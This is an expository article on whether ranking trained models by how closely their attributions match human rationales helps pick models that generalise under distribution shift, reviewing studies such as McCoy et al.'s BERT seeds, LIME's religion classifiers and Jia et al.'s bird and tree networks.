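# Choosing models by the plausibility of their explanations: does it find the ones that work out of distribution?

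## The problem of choosing a model before the new data arrive

In machine learning, model selection means choosing one of several trained models. The candidates may differ in architecture, in settings such as the learning rate (hyperparameters), in training time, or only in the random seed, which fixes their starting weights and the order of the training examples. The choice is hard when the model will be used on data unlike its training data, because nobody yet has labelled examples from the new setting. One proposal is to inspect the candidates' explanations and prefer the model that seems to base its answers on the evidence a person would cite. This method appeals mainly because it needs no labels from the new setting, but it is much less clear whether it picks the right model.

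Developers usually divide the labelled data into three parts. They fit each candidate model's parameters on the training set, then keep the candidate that scores best on the validation set, which was not used for fitting. They hold back the test set until the end, when it gives an accuracy estimate that the selection has not inflated. All three sets normally come from the same source, and such data are called in-distribution (ID). As long as the model is later used on ID data, validation accuracy directly estimates how accurate it will be in use, which is why it is the default criterion for choosing a model.

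Often the model meets something else. A tumour classifier moves to a hospital that stains its tissue slides differently, or a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews gets restaurant reviews. This is distribution shift, and the new data are out-of-distribution (OOD). Accuracy usually falls, but a fall does not by itself spoil the choice. Write $H$ for the candidate pool and $L_{\text{val}}$ for the loss (the error score) on validation data. Ordinary selection picks

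$$h_{\text{val}} = \arg\min_{h \in H} L_{\text{val}}(h)$$

and, as Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, point out, this stays useful under shift so long as the validation loss puts the candidates in roughly the same order as the loss after deployment. They call the agreement between the two orders rank transfer and measure it with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A shift that costs every candidate ten points does no harm to the choice. A shift that reorders them does, however precise the validation scores are.

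Researchers who design training methods for out-of-distribution data face the same problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that such a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces.

### One hundred models with the same validation score

In the best-known demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset. The model must decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

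The 100 runs were nearly interchangeable on held-out MNLI data. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 got at least the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right.

McCoy and his co-authors then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This often works on MNLI, but it fails on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these subject-object swaps, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. On similar pairs with a prepositional phrase in the first sentence, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the better models did only modestly well, and many did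 far worse than chance. On most HANS categories, however, accuracy was fairly consistent across models.

A developer choosing among these models by validation accuracy would have seen a spread of 1.2 points, while accuracy on the swapped sentences varied by 66 points. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the 100 models as two groups, one that used syntax with some success and one with a strategy close to a bag of words, which ignores word order. Both strategies give about the same score on MNLI. McCoy and his co-authors conjecture that training has many equally attractive end points and that the seed determines which one a run reaches.

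The effect also appears outside HANS, which was built to be difficult. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a newer text classifier with 15 seeds on short passages from film reviews. On ID test data, its average F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 94.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds. On a different collection of film reviews, the average was 91.0 and the standard deviation was 4.4, about nine times as large. The standard deviation on Yelp reviews was only 1.0, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on which new data the model is tested on.

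### When validation accuracy ranks models correctly

For many shifts, validation accuracy works well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, assembled more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers, and plotted ID against OOD accuracy. Once they rescaled both axes with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, the points fell close to a straight line:

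$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

The fit had an R² of 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Changing hyperparameters, training time or the amount of training data moved models along the line. Since $\Phi$ is an increasing function, a positive slope means that, of two models on the line, the one with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy, even if both lose a lot of accuracy on the new data. A developer needs this ordering to choose a model. But an R² near 1 across such a varied collection is weak evidence about the order of candidates whose ID accuracies are within a point of each other, as those of the 100 BERTs were.

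Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the OOD data come from an unseen hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The researchers' theory gives some idea of why. In a simple setting with normally distributed data, they proved that the line appears when the direction of the shift is independent of what the classifiers have learned. The line may not appear if an adversary uses knowledge of the classifiers to choose the direction.

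Even without an adversary, models that do better on ID data can do worse on OOD data if the training data contain a spurious feature, one that predicts the label there but misleads elsewhere. Suppose one kind of animal mostly appears against snow in the training photographs and against grass after deployment. A model that relies more on the background will do better on ID data and worse on OOD data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) proved a minimal version for linear regression, in which adding a spurious feature lowers the ID loss and raises the OOD loss. They also found the pattern in real data. On Camelyon17, they took ten networks with different pretraining seeds, retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, and compared the resulting versions within each network. Versions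 with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. This trend disappeared when the researchers pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions from the tenth pass, which is how they think earlier studies missed it. Four of five further datasets showed inverse patterns to some extent. In such cases, choosing by ID accuracy necessarily discards the best OOD models.

Researchers have since disagreed about how common these cases are. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation negative. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argued that most popular benchmarks show a strong positive correlation because they contain no harmful change in spurious correlations, and so do not test what they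 are meant to test.

A second paper with the same first author, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), searched standard OOD test sets for subsets on which models with higher ID accuracy tend to have lower OOD accuracy. For chest X-rays, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over the full set of 71,433 images and −0.60 over a subset of 55,000. In PACS, a set of object pictures in different artistic styles, the largest clearly reversed subset was only 250 images out of 3,929. A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the controls matter. The reversal held for models that weren't used in the search, while random subsets kept the positive correlation and the most frequently misclassified images showed almost no correlation. I think this is good evidence that such subsets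 exist, but it doesn't show how often the data in a real deployment look like one.

In measurements from 2026, models' performance on the original data sometimes predicted their performance on new data and sometimes did not, often within one study. Nagarsekar and colleagues trained pools of 48 small networks on problems from biology. Rank transfer was between 0.44 and 0.77 on the molecular tasks, even where the deployment molecules differed in structure from the training ones. It was 0.19 for predicting responses to unseen drugs, and 0.01 and −0.10 on two protein tasks. In the task that gave −0.10, every deployment protein was fitter than any in the training data, and the best model in deployment was four times as wide as the one with the best validation score. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution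 shift*, found a similar divide on seven engineering datasets. Gains from tuning on the original data carried over when the new data overlapped with the old, but the correlation was 0.04 when the new data lay beyond the old range or came from a different regime, such as an engine fault absent from training.

Validation scores can also be too close to perfect to help choose between models. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a fake-news classifier averaged an F1 of 0.9999 on validation data and 0.26 on new test topics over five seeds. Part of that drop came from a badly placed decision threshold, since the best possible threshold would have given a test F1 of 0.80. Even with a better threshold, though, validation scores that agree to the third decimal place cannot be used to choose between seeds.

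So ID accuracy is a good guide under some shifts and useless or misleading under others, and Teney and colleagues stress that nobody can know beforehand which kind of shift a task will involve. A developer therefore has reason to want a second selection signal, meaning any other number that ranks the candidate models.

### Four terms and one film review

Take an invented review, "The plot drags but the acting is superb", with the label "positive". A human rationale is the set of words that a person marks as the reason for the label, here perhaps "acting" and "superb". An attribution is a score for each word that estimates how much it contributed to a model's output. Two models that both answer "positive" might have these attributions:

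| | The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Plausibility is how closely the attribution agrees with the human rationale. Model A puts 0.75 of its total attribution on the two marked words and model B puts 0.17 there, so A's explanation is more plausible.

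Faithfulness is how accurately the attribution reflects what the model relied on, regardless of the human rationale. One way to check it is ablation, which means deleting a word and seeing how the output changes. If deleting "superb" leaves A's answer unchanged while deleting "but" reverses it, A's explanation is plausible but unfaithful. If deleting "but" also reverses B's answer, B's explanation is implausible but, on this point at least, faithful. An explanation can therefore have either property without the other, and the table shows only plausibility.

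### The argument for choosing by plausibility

Someone who would choose model A over model B on the strength of such tables, averaged over many reviews, needs four premises:

1. The attribution shows what the model uses.
2. If the attribution agrees with the human rationale, the model uses what people use.
3. What people use still works under the shift.
4. Differences in the score between candidates are large and reliable enough to choose by.

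The first premise is about faithfulness. Ferreira and colleagues note that one attribution technique may highlight the words a person would mark even though the model relies on other words, which a different technique might reveal.

The second premise adds to the first because an attribution shows which words a model relies on, but not how the model uses them. In the pair about the doctor and the lawyer, a model that parses the sentences and a model that only counts shared words could both rely on "doctor", "visited" and "lawyer". Their highlights could match each other and a person's, even though only one of the models gives the right answer.

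The third premise is more about the world than the model. "Superb" is praise in both film and restaurant reviews, but "predictable" criticizes a film's plot and praises a car's brakes. A model that uses "predictable" just as a film critic would may therefore go wrong on car reviews.

The fourth premise is that a difference in score reflects a real difference between models, and even validation accuracy can fail to meet it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task, using different random seeds. The 15% of runs with the highest validation scores beat the average by only 0.09 percentage points on the test set, which had no deliberate distribution shift. Most of the apparent difference between models was noise from the finite validation set. A plausibility score also comes from a finite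 set of examples, and it varies further with the choice of attribution technique and with disagreements among human annotators.

The experiments described below test each premise. The conclusion also needs its own test, because plausibility could correlate with OOD accuracy for reasons unrelated to the argument.

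## How a plausibility score is computed and used to rank models

To rank candidates by plausibility, a developer needs examples on which people have marked rationales, usually validation examples from the original source. Every candidate runs on the same examples. An attribution technique turns each run into one score per word, a metric compares those scores with the marked words, and the average over the examples is the candidate's plausibility. For a candidate $h$ and $n$ examples,

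$$P(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m\big(E(h, x_i),\, r_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the text, $r_i$ is the human rationale (1 for each marked word and 0 for the rest), $E$ is the attribution technique and $m$ is the metric. Sorting the candidates by $P(h)$ gives the ranking. The developer has to choose both $E$ and $m$.

### From a model to word scores

The text classifiers Ferreira and colleagues studied are transformers, like BERT. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each as a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention weights determine how much each token's updated vector draws on the vectors of the other tokens. The classifier adds a summary token to the text and computes its answer from that token's vector in the top layer.

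**Top-layer attention** scores a word by the weight the summary token gives the word's position in the last layer, averaged over the layer's parallel attention units, or heads. This is a local attribution because it uses only one layer, and it takes almost no extra compute because the model calculates these weights anyway. But by the top layer, the vector at the position of "superb" also contains information from the other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how much this matters in a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the top-layer attention weights averaged only 0.29.

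**Attention rollout**, which the same paper introduced, follows the weights down through all the layers and is therefore global. Let $A^l$ be the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads. Each layer also passes its old vectors forward unchanged, so rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$ and then multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat{A}^l = 0.5A^l + 0.5I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^L \cdots \hat{A}^2\hat{A}^1$$

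Suppose that, after this adjustment, the summary token takes 0.3 from the position of "but" in layer 2, which took 0.4 from "superb" in layer 1. That path adds 0.12 to the score for "superb", and rollout sums all such paths. In the verb experiment, rollout scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the effects of blanking. On a sentiment model, their correlation with gradients was only 0.13, and that of raw attention was 0.09. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same scores whichever label is being explained.

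**Input-times-gradient** does depend on the label. The gradient measures how fast the model's output $f_c$ for label $c$ would change if one of the numbers in a word's vector changed slightly. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding up the products gives the score for word $j$:

$$s_j = \sum_d x_{jd}\,\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{jd}}$$

In a linear model without a constant term, these scores add up exactly to the output. In a neural network, they are an approximation that holds near the current input. The technique is global because the gradient passes back through every layer.

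**ALTI**, from Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, is also global and looks at the vectors as well as the attention weights. A position with a large weight may still contribute little if its vector is small. In each layer, ALTI splits the output $y_i$ of the attention step into a part $T_i(x_j)$ from each position $j$, and gives more credit to parts that lie closer to the whole:

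$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_i(x_j)\|_1\big)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI scales the contributions to each position so that they sum to 1, then multiplies the layers' contribution matrices together, as rollout does.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) objected that such methods reduce each vector to a single number at every layer and ignore both the feed-forward half of the layer and the final classifier. Their method, **DecompX**, keeps a separate vector for each input token's share and carries these vectors through the whole model. Where the model applies a nonlinear function, DecompX substitutes a straight line that gives the same output for the current input, so the shares still add up. The score for a label is then the sum of signed contributions from the tokens. If the score for "positive" is 2.0, "superb"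 might contribute 1.9, "acting" 0.6, "dull" −0.7 and the other words 0.2. Ferreira and colleagues also used a version that stops before the classifier and gives unsigned contributions.

Modarressi and colleagues compared attribution techniques by masking the words that each ranked highest in a set of film-review sentences. A larger fall in the model's accuracy suggests a more faithful attribution. Accuracy fell furthest with DecompX, to 40.8% averaged over different amounts of masking, compared with 57.7% for ALTI and 66.7% for input-times-gradient. But DecompX and ALTI are computationally demanding, and Ferreira and colleagues could not run either on full-length film reviews, which averaged 786 tokens.

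### From word scores to one number

Take the invented review "a dull plot but superb acting", with the label "positive" and the rationale "superb acting". Two models give these scores:

| | a | dull | plot | but | superb | acting | AUC | Average precision | Recall at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

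AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. The two marked and four unmarked words form eight pairs. The marked word scores higher in all eight pairs under model A, but in only six under model B, because "dull" outscores both marked words. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

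Average precision is calculated by going down the ranking, taking the share of words so far that are marked each time a marked word appears, and averaging those shares. Model B ranks "superb" second (1/2) and "acting" third (2/3), so its average precision is 0.58. Recall at $k$ is the share of marked words that appear among the $k$ highest-scoring words. Model B's top two words are "dull" and "superb", which include one of the two marked words, so its recall at 2 is 1/2.

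In *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (2021), Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compute all three metrics within each example and then average them, because raw scores from different examples may not be comparable. They warn that AUC can be misleadingly high when few words are marked. For example, if a 100-word review has only two marked words and they rank 11th and 12th, AUC is 0.90 but average precision is 0.13.

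Spearman correlation, the measure of rank transfer, works better with graded importance scores than with a yes-or-no rationale, which leaves most words tied. It can also measure how similar two models' attributions are. The correlation between model A's and model B's attributions is 0.81, which is high given how far apart their plausibility scores are.

For images, a common score is region overlap, or intersection over union, which is the area that the model's highlight and the human's share, divided by the area that either covers. The score depends on the threshold used to turn the heat map into a region. In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues report precision and recall for one heat map at thresholds of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which imply overlaps of about 0.22, 0.10 and 0.04. They prefer AUC, which needs no threshold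 and is 0.64 for this map. The overlap expected by chance also depends on the sizes of the two regions.

All of these metrics penalise model B for its weight on "dull", perhaps unfairly. The annotator marked the reasons for "positive", but the review is mixed, and a careful reader would count "dull" against the film. An unsigned score cannot show whether model B does the same or wrongly treats "dull" as praise. Input-times-gradient and DecompX produce signed scores, but Ferreira and colleagues take their absolute values, which removes the distinction there too. If "dull" had kept a score of −0.35, model B's AUC would have been 1.

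### Three selection rules

The simplest rule is to choose the candidate with the highest plausibility. This rule ignores accuracy, so it can select a poor classifier whose attributions are plausible. Jia and colleagues trained seven networks to recognise bird species and scored their Guided GradCAM attributions. SqueezeNet's attributions scored higher than Inception-V3's (AUC 0.678 versus 0.662), but its accuracy was much lower (61.4% versus 76.5%).

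Another rule uses plausibility only as a tie-break. The developer keeps every candidate whose validation accuracy is within some margin of the best, then picks the one with the most plausible explanations. Jia and colleagues give an invented example in which they choose this way between two decision trees with the same validation accuracy. The margin should reflect the noise in the accuracy estimate. With 872 validation sentences, as in Ferreira and colleagues' data, an accuracy of 93% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A margin of 1.2 points would have kept all 100 BERT models in the experiment by McCoy and his co-authors.

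The remaining option is to trade accuracy against plausibility. Jia and colleagues use a weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(h) = \alpha\,\text{acc}(h) + (1-\alpha)\,P(h), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the ranking depends only on accuracy, and at $\alpha = 0$ only on plausibility. In between, the influence of each score depends on how much it varies across the candidates as well as on its weight. If the candidates' accuracies span 1.2 points and their plausibility scores span 10, plausibility largely determines the ranking at $\alpha = 0.5$, and the weighted ranges are equal only at about $\alpha = 0.89$.

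A tutorial for the software library teex, *Leveraging explanation quality for model selection*, tried eleven values of $\alpha$ on pet photographs. For a pretrained SqueezeNet, the score correlated best with test accuracy at $\alpha = 0.1$. For a pretrained ResNet-18, the best value was 1, and plausibility alone gave a correlation of −0.33. However, nearly all the ResNet-18 versions had almost perfect test accuracy, so there was little difference between them to rank. The tutorial suggests trying a range of values and choosing the model that ranks first most often.

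A developer can also plot the candidates without fixing $\alpha$, as *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) does with accuracy on one axis and plausibility on the other. The useful candidates lie on the Pareto frontier, where no other model is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Someone still has to choose among them by deciding how much accuracy to give up. The plot can show compromises that a weighted sum would never select. For example, if three models have accuracy and plausibility of (0.94, 0.50), (0.92, 0.58) and (0.88, 0.80), all three are on the frontier, but no value of $\alpha$ selects the middle one.

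### What the rationales cost

Adding candidate models requires no new annotation because the same marked words are used to score all of them. Fomicheva and colleagues paid about 4,000 euros to have about 4,600 machine translations annotated in four language pairs. Three or four annotators per pair marked the words that explained their quality ratings. They often disagreed, with word-level Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.42 to 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote combined their marks into a single rationale.

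Some studies use annotations that take less work to produce. To annotate 50 Yelp reviews, Ferreira and colleagues annotated five other reviews by hand, had a language model imitate them, and corrected its output. Jia and colleagues used the rectangles that came with the bird photographs. These rectangles include background, so a model that uses only the bird scores lower because its explanation leaves out the rest of the rectangle. For a set of 534 photographs, some of them showing kahikatea trees, experts instead selected the tree pixels.

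A developer needs more rationales when the candidates are closer in plausibility. If AUC varies between reviews with a standard deviation of 0.3, a candidate's average has a standard error of 0.04 over 50 reviews and 0.01 over 900. The number of rationales matters most for the tie-break, where only plausibility separates the finalists. A shortlist saves computation because only the finalists need attributions. Tuning the weighted sum's $\alpha$ for the new setting would require labelled examples that the developer lacks.

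### Rankings that reverse

The choice of attribution technique can change which model ranks first. Among Jia and colleagues' seven bird classifiers, ResNet-50 ranked first and VGG-11 sixth under both Guided GradCAM and Saliency, a plain gradient method. Under GradientShap, VGG-11 ranked first and ResNet-50 fifth, though all seven scores were between 0.62 and 0.65, so VGG-11's lead was small.

Ferreira and colleagues' results contain a much larger reversal. They trained one group of classifiers to make top-layer attention match human rationales closely, and another group to make rollout match them. The first group had an average AUC of 0.88 and the second had 0.63 when measured by top-layer attention. The first had 0.58 and the second had 0.77 when measured by DecompX with the classifier included. A developer using top-layer attention, a local technique that takes little compute, would have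 preferred the group that scored worse under DecompX, which is more faithful.

Changing only the metric can have a similar effect. On full-length film reviews, again measured by top-layer attention, ordinary classifiers had a slightly higher AUC than the attention-trained group (0.70 against 0.69) but a lower average precision (0.28 against 0.32). The AUC gap is smaller than the variation between seeds, so the main discrepancy is that average precision shows a difference between the groups and AUC does not. In Fomicheva and colleagues' Estonian–English results, one system scored higher than another on AUC (0.84 against 0.82) but lower on average precision (0.71 against 0.74).

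Applying a threshold can reverse the ranking of two models. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) compared networks that treat a film review as a graph of connected words. With one explainer, a network called GIN scored slightly higher than one called GAT on the area under the precision–recall curve, 0.45 to 0.43. On F1, which requires each word to be either highlighted or not, GIN scored much lower, 0.35 to 0.54. The threshold was each explanation's mean score, which highlighted an average of 410 words for GIN and 149 for GAT, compared with 165 in the human rationales.

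Rathee and colleagues conclude that a low plausibility score may be caused by either the model or the explainer, and that the score doesn't show which. Ablation tests can help researchers choose an explainer, since these tests need no human rationales and no labels from the new setting, but they don't help in choosing a metric.

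## Early attempts to choose models by their explanations

Much of the early support for choosing models by their explanations came from a small experiment with newsgroup messages. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) showed people explanations from two text classifiers and asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Most people chose correctly, even though the other classifier had higher test accuracy. Some later researchers replaced the human judge with a plausibility score, and others gave people a similar task with image classifiers. Their results were weaker or mixed.

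### Crowd workers and two religion classifiers

The explanations came from LIME, an attribution technique introduced in the same paper. LIME needs no access to a model's inner workings. It deletes random sets of words from a document, runs the classifier on each shortened copy, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

Here $f(z)$ is the classifier's output for copy $z$, $z'$ indicates which words the copy still contains, and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original document $x$. The linear model is limited to a few words, and their coefficients are the explanation. If a classifier gives "atheism" a probability of about 0.9 for copies that contain the word "Posting" and about 0.5 for copies that don't, "Posting" gets a coefficient of about 0.4.

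The two classifiers had to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages contained many clues unrelated to religion. "Posting", which comes from the message headers, occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Ribeiro says in a podcast interview, Data Skeptic's *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, that the name Keith appeared in 12% of the atheism messages and in none of the Christian ones.

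The researchers trained one classifier on the original messages. They trained another of the same kind after removing many of the words they expected to be useless on other data. On held-out messages, the first classifier was 94.0% accurate and the second 88.6%. The researchers also collected 819 web pages for each class as out-of-distribution data. On these pages, the first classifier was 57.3% accurate and the second 69.0%.

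The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each saw six documents, with up to six highlighted words per document for each classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues tested four conditions with 100 people each, combining two attribution techniques with two ways of choosing the documents, random selection and submodular pick. Submodular pick first scores each word's importance across all the documents, then repeatedly adds the document that covers the most remaining importance. The judges are therefore very likely to see a word like "Posting", which affects many predictions.

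People did well in all four conditions, and best with LIME and submodular pick. A blog summary with the same title as the paper, *Why should I trust you?* (2016), gives the success rate in that condition as 89%. Most participants said they chose one classifier because it clearly used more meaningful words.

That 89% is a share of people, all of whom judged the same pair of classifiers. It shows that people reliably notice this particular flaw, but not how often explanations would identify the better of two models in general. The researchers had created the difference by removing words they considered irrelevant, so participants mainly had to agree that "Posting" has little to do with religion. No group chose without explanations, and the comparison was with choosing by test accuracy, which gives the wrong answer for this pair.

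The task also suited the method in two other ways. The classifiers' only input was which words a message contained, so they had fewer ways to misuse a relevant word than a model that also processes word order. Words about religion also mean much the same on a website as in a newsgroup.

For a simulation in the same paper, the researchers added ten artificial features to product reviews. Each feature was twice as common in one class as in the other in the training and validation data, but equally common in both classes in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees) until they found pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other and whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. A program simulating the user chose, based on explanations, the classifier that relied less on the artificial features. Over 800 runs, the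 program did best with LIME and submodular pick, and only slightly better than guessing with explanations based on gradients.

The poor result for gradients supports the premise that an attribution must be faithful to be useful for selecting models. In a separate check on simple models whose important words the researchers knew, LIME found more than 90% of those words and the gradient method found far fewer. But the simulated user recognised every artificial feature it was shown, because it had a list of them that a real user would not have.

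The paper's best-known example tested whether people would trust a single bad model, not which of several they would choose. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed its predictions to 27 graduate students and professors. Ten trusted it before seeing explanations and three afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. So explanations helped experts reject a bad model, although nearly half had thought of snow before seeing them.

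### Bird and tree photographs

Jia and colleagues replaced the human judge with a plausibility score, measured by AUC. They expected accurate models to have more plausible explanations, and tested this on their seven networks with four attribution techniques. They used the 11,788 bird photographs of the CUB-200-2011 dataset and a smaller dataset of their own, in which the networks had to detect kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer.

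Across the seven networks, test accuracy and plausibility correlated at 0.52 to 0.75 for the birds, depending on the attribution technique, and at 0.67 to 0.79 for the trees. Jia and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but with only seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one of the eight correlations does.

The bird result also depends heavily on AlexNet, the oldest network, which had by far the lowest accuracy and mostly implausible explanations. Without AlexNet, the published figures give correlations of −0.03 for Guided GradCAM, 0.13 for Saliency, −0.52 for GradientShap and 0.15 for backpropagation, so plausibility was almost useless for predicting which of the six better networks was most accurate. The tree result is less fragile, since leaving out DenseNet, the most accurate network, lowers the Guided GradCAM correlation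 from 0.74 to 0.53. But accuracies in the tree test ranged only from 92.6% to 98.1%, a difference of six photographs out of 108.

Jia and colleagues also followed each network through 50 rounds of training. Accuracy and plausibility were positively correlated for every network, technique and dataset, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.97. Both tend to improve as a network learns, so these correlations may mostly reflect the difference between early and late versions of a network, which validation accuracy can also detect.

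They then used plausibility to choose a model. They split the tree photographs at random, with 20% for training, 10% for validation and 70% for testing, and saved 50 versions of each network during training. They selected models by a weighted sum of validation accuracy and plausibility, using eleven values of the weight $\alpha$, and repeated the whole procedure ten times with new random splits.

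With the best $\alpha$ for each network, the selected versions were 0.25 to 0.88 percentage points more accurate on the test photographs than versions selected by validation accuracy alone, except for SqueezeNet, which showed no gain. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because finding the best $\alpha$ requires looking at the test results. Fixing $\alpha$ in advance at any of the tested values from 0.5 to 0.9 would have given an average gain of 0.2 to 0.3 points across the seven networks, or about one photograph in a test set of 374.

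Choosing by plausibility alone did worse than choosing by validation accuracy for six of the seven networks, by as much as 5.3 points for Inception-V3. Across the saved versions, plausibility had a correlation with test accuracy of between 0.43 and 0.60, compared with 0.74 to 0.87 for validation accuracy.

Another reason for caution is that differences of one or two points in this experiment may well be noise. In a further test with AlexNet, the researchers used human rationales for only a tenth of the validation photographs, about five, and plausibility alone selected versions with an average test accuracy of 82.3%. When they used rationales for all the photographs, average accuracy fell to 79.9%, even though more rationales should make the plausibility score more reliable.

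All the test photographs came from the same collections as the training photographs, so these are ID results and offer limited evidence about choosing a model for new data. With about 53 validation photographs, an accuracy of 82% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and a second measure can help simply by reducing noise. Jia and colleagues recommend their method for cases like this, where validation data are scarce.

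Under distribution shift, though, spurious correlations are a bigger problem than noise. If kahikatea trees in this collection tended to stand in a certain kind of field, a network could learn to recognise the field instead of the trees, and testing it on a random split of the same data wouldn't reveal this. And if plausibility is useful only because it correlates with ID accuracy, it will fail as a guide under shift wherever ID accuracy does.

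### Alignment scores for nearly 200 image classifiers

In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan of MIT compared models that did differ under a distribution shift. They averaged the agreement between heat maps and human-marked regions over whole datasets. They measured agreement by region overlap and by the pointing game, which depends only on whether the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the human region.

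They planted a misleading cue in two tasks. In the first, networks read handwritten digits from images with a coloured square in the corner, and the square's colour revealed the digit. In the second, networks decided whether a person was smiling, and black-haired people in the training photographs were far more likely to be smiling than blond people. For each task, the researchers trained one network on data with the cue and another on data with the cue removed.

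| Model | Accuracy with the cue present | Accuracy with the cue removed | Top pixel in the human region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained without the cue | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% |
| Digits, trained with the cue | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Smiles, trained without the cue | 91.8% | 92.4% | 26.3% |
| Smiles, trained with the cue | 93.6% | 66.2% | 0.0% |

In both tasks, choosing by accuracy on data with the cue would select the wrong network, while choosing by pointing-game score would select the right one. The score could also be computed without knowing about the cue, as long as the digit or mouth was marked. But the researchers had put the coloured square outside the digit so that the two could be distinguished on a heat map. If they had coloured the digit itself, a network that used only the colour could have scored well.

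Their next experiment shows that the score can raise a false alarm. They trained three networks on the same balanced set of faces, with accuracies of 93%, 92% and 93%. The top pixel was on the mouth in 84% of photographs for the first network, 0.2% for the second and 39% for the third. The second network relied mostly on the nose. If the human rationale covers only the mouth, this network scores about as badly as the one that had learned to use hair colour, even though it was trained on data without that bias.

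Bang and colleagues argue that a smile also shows in the eyes and cheeks, and that developers should compare a model with several acceptable rationales. They suggest that a developer who expects people to wear masks might prefer a network that doesn't depend on the mouth. The nose network would be a poor choice in that case, since most masks also cover the nose.

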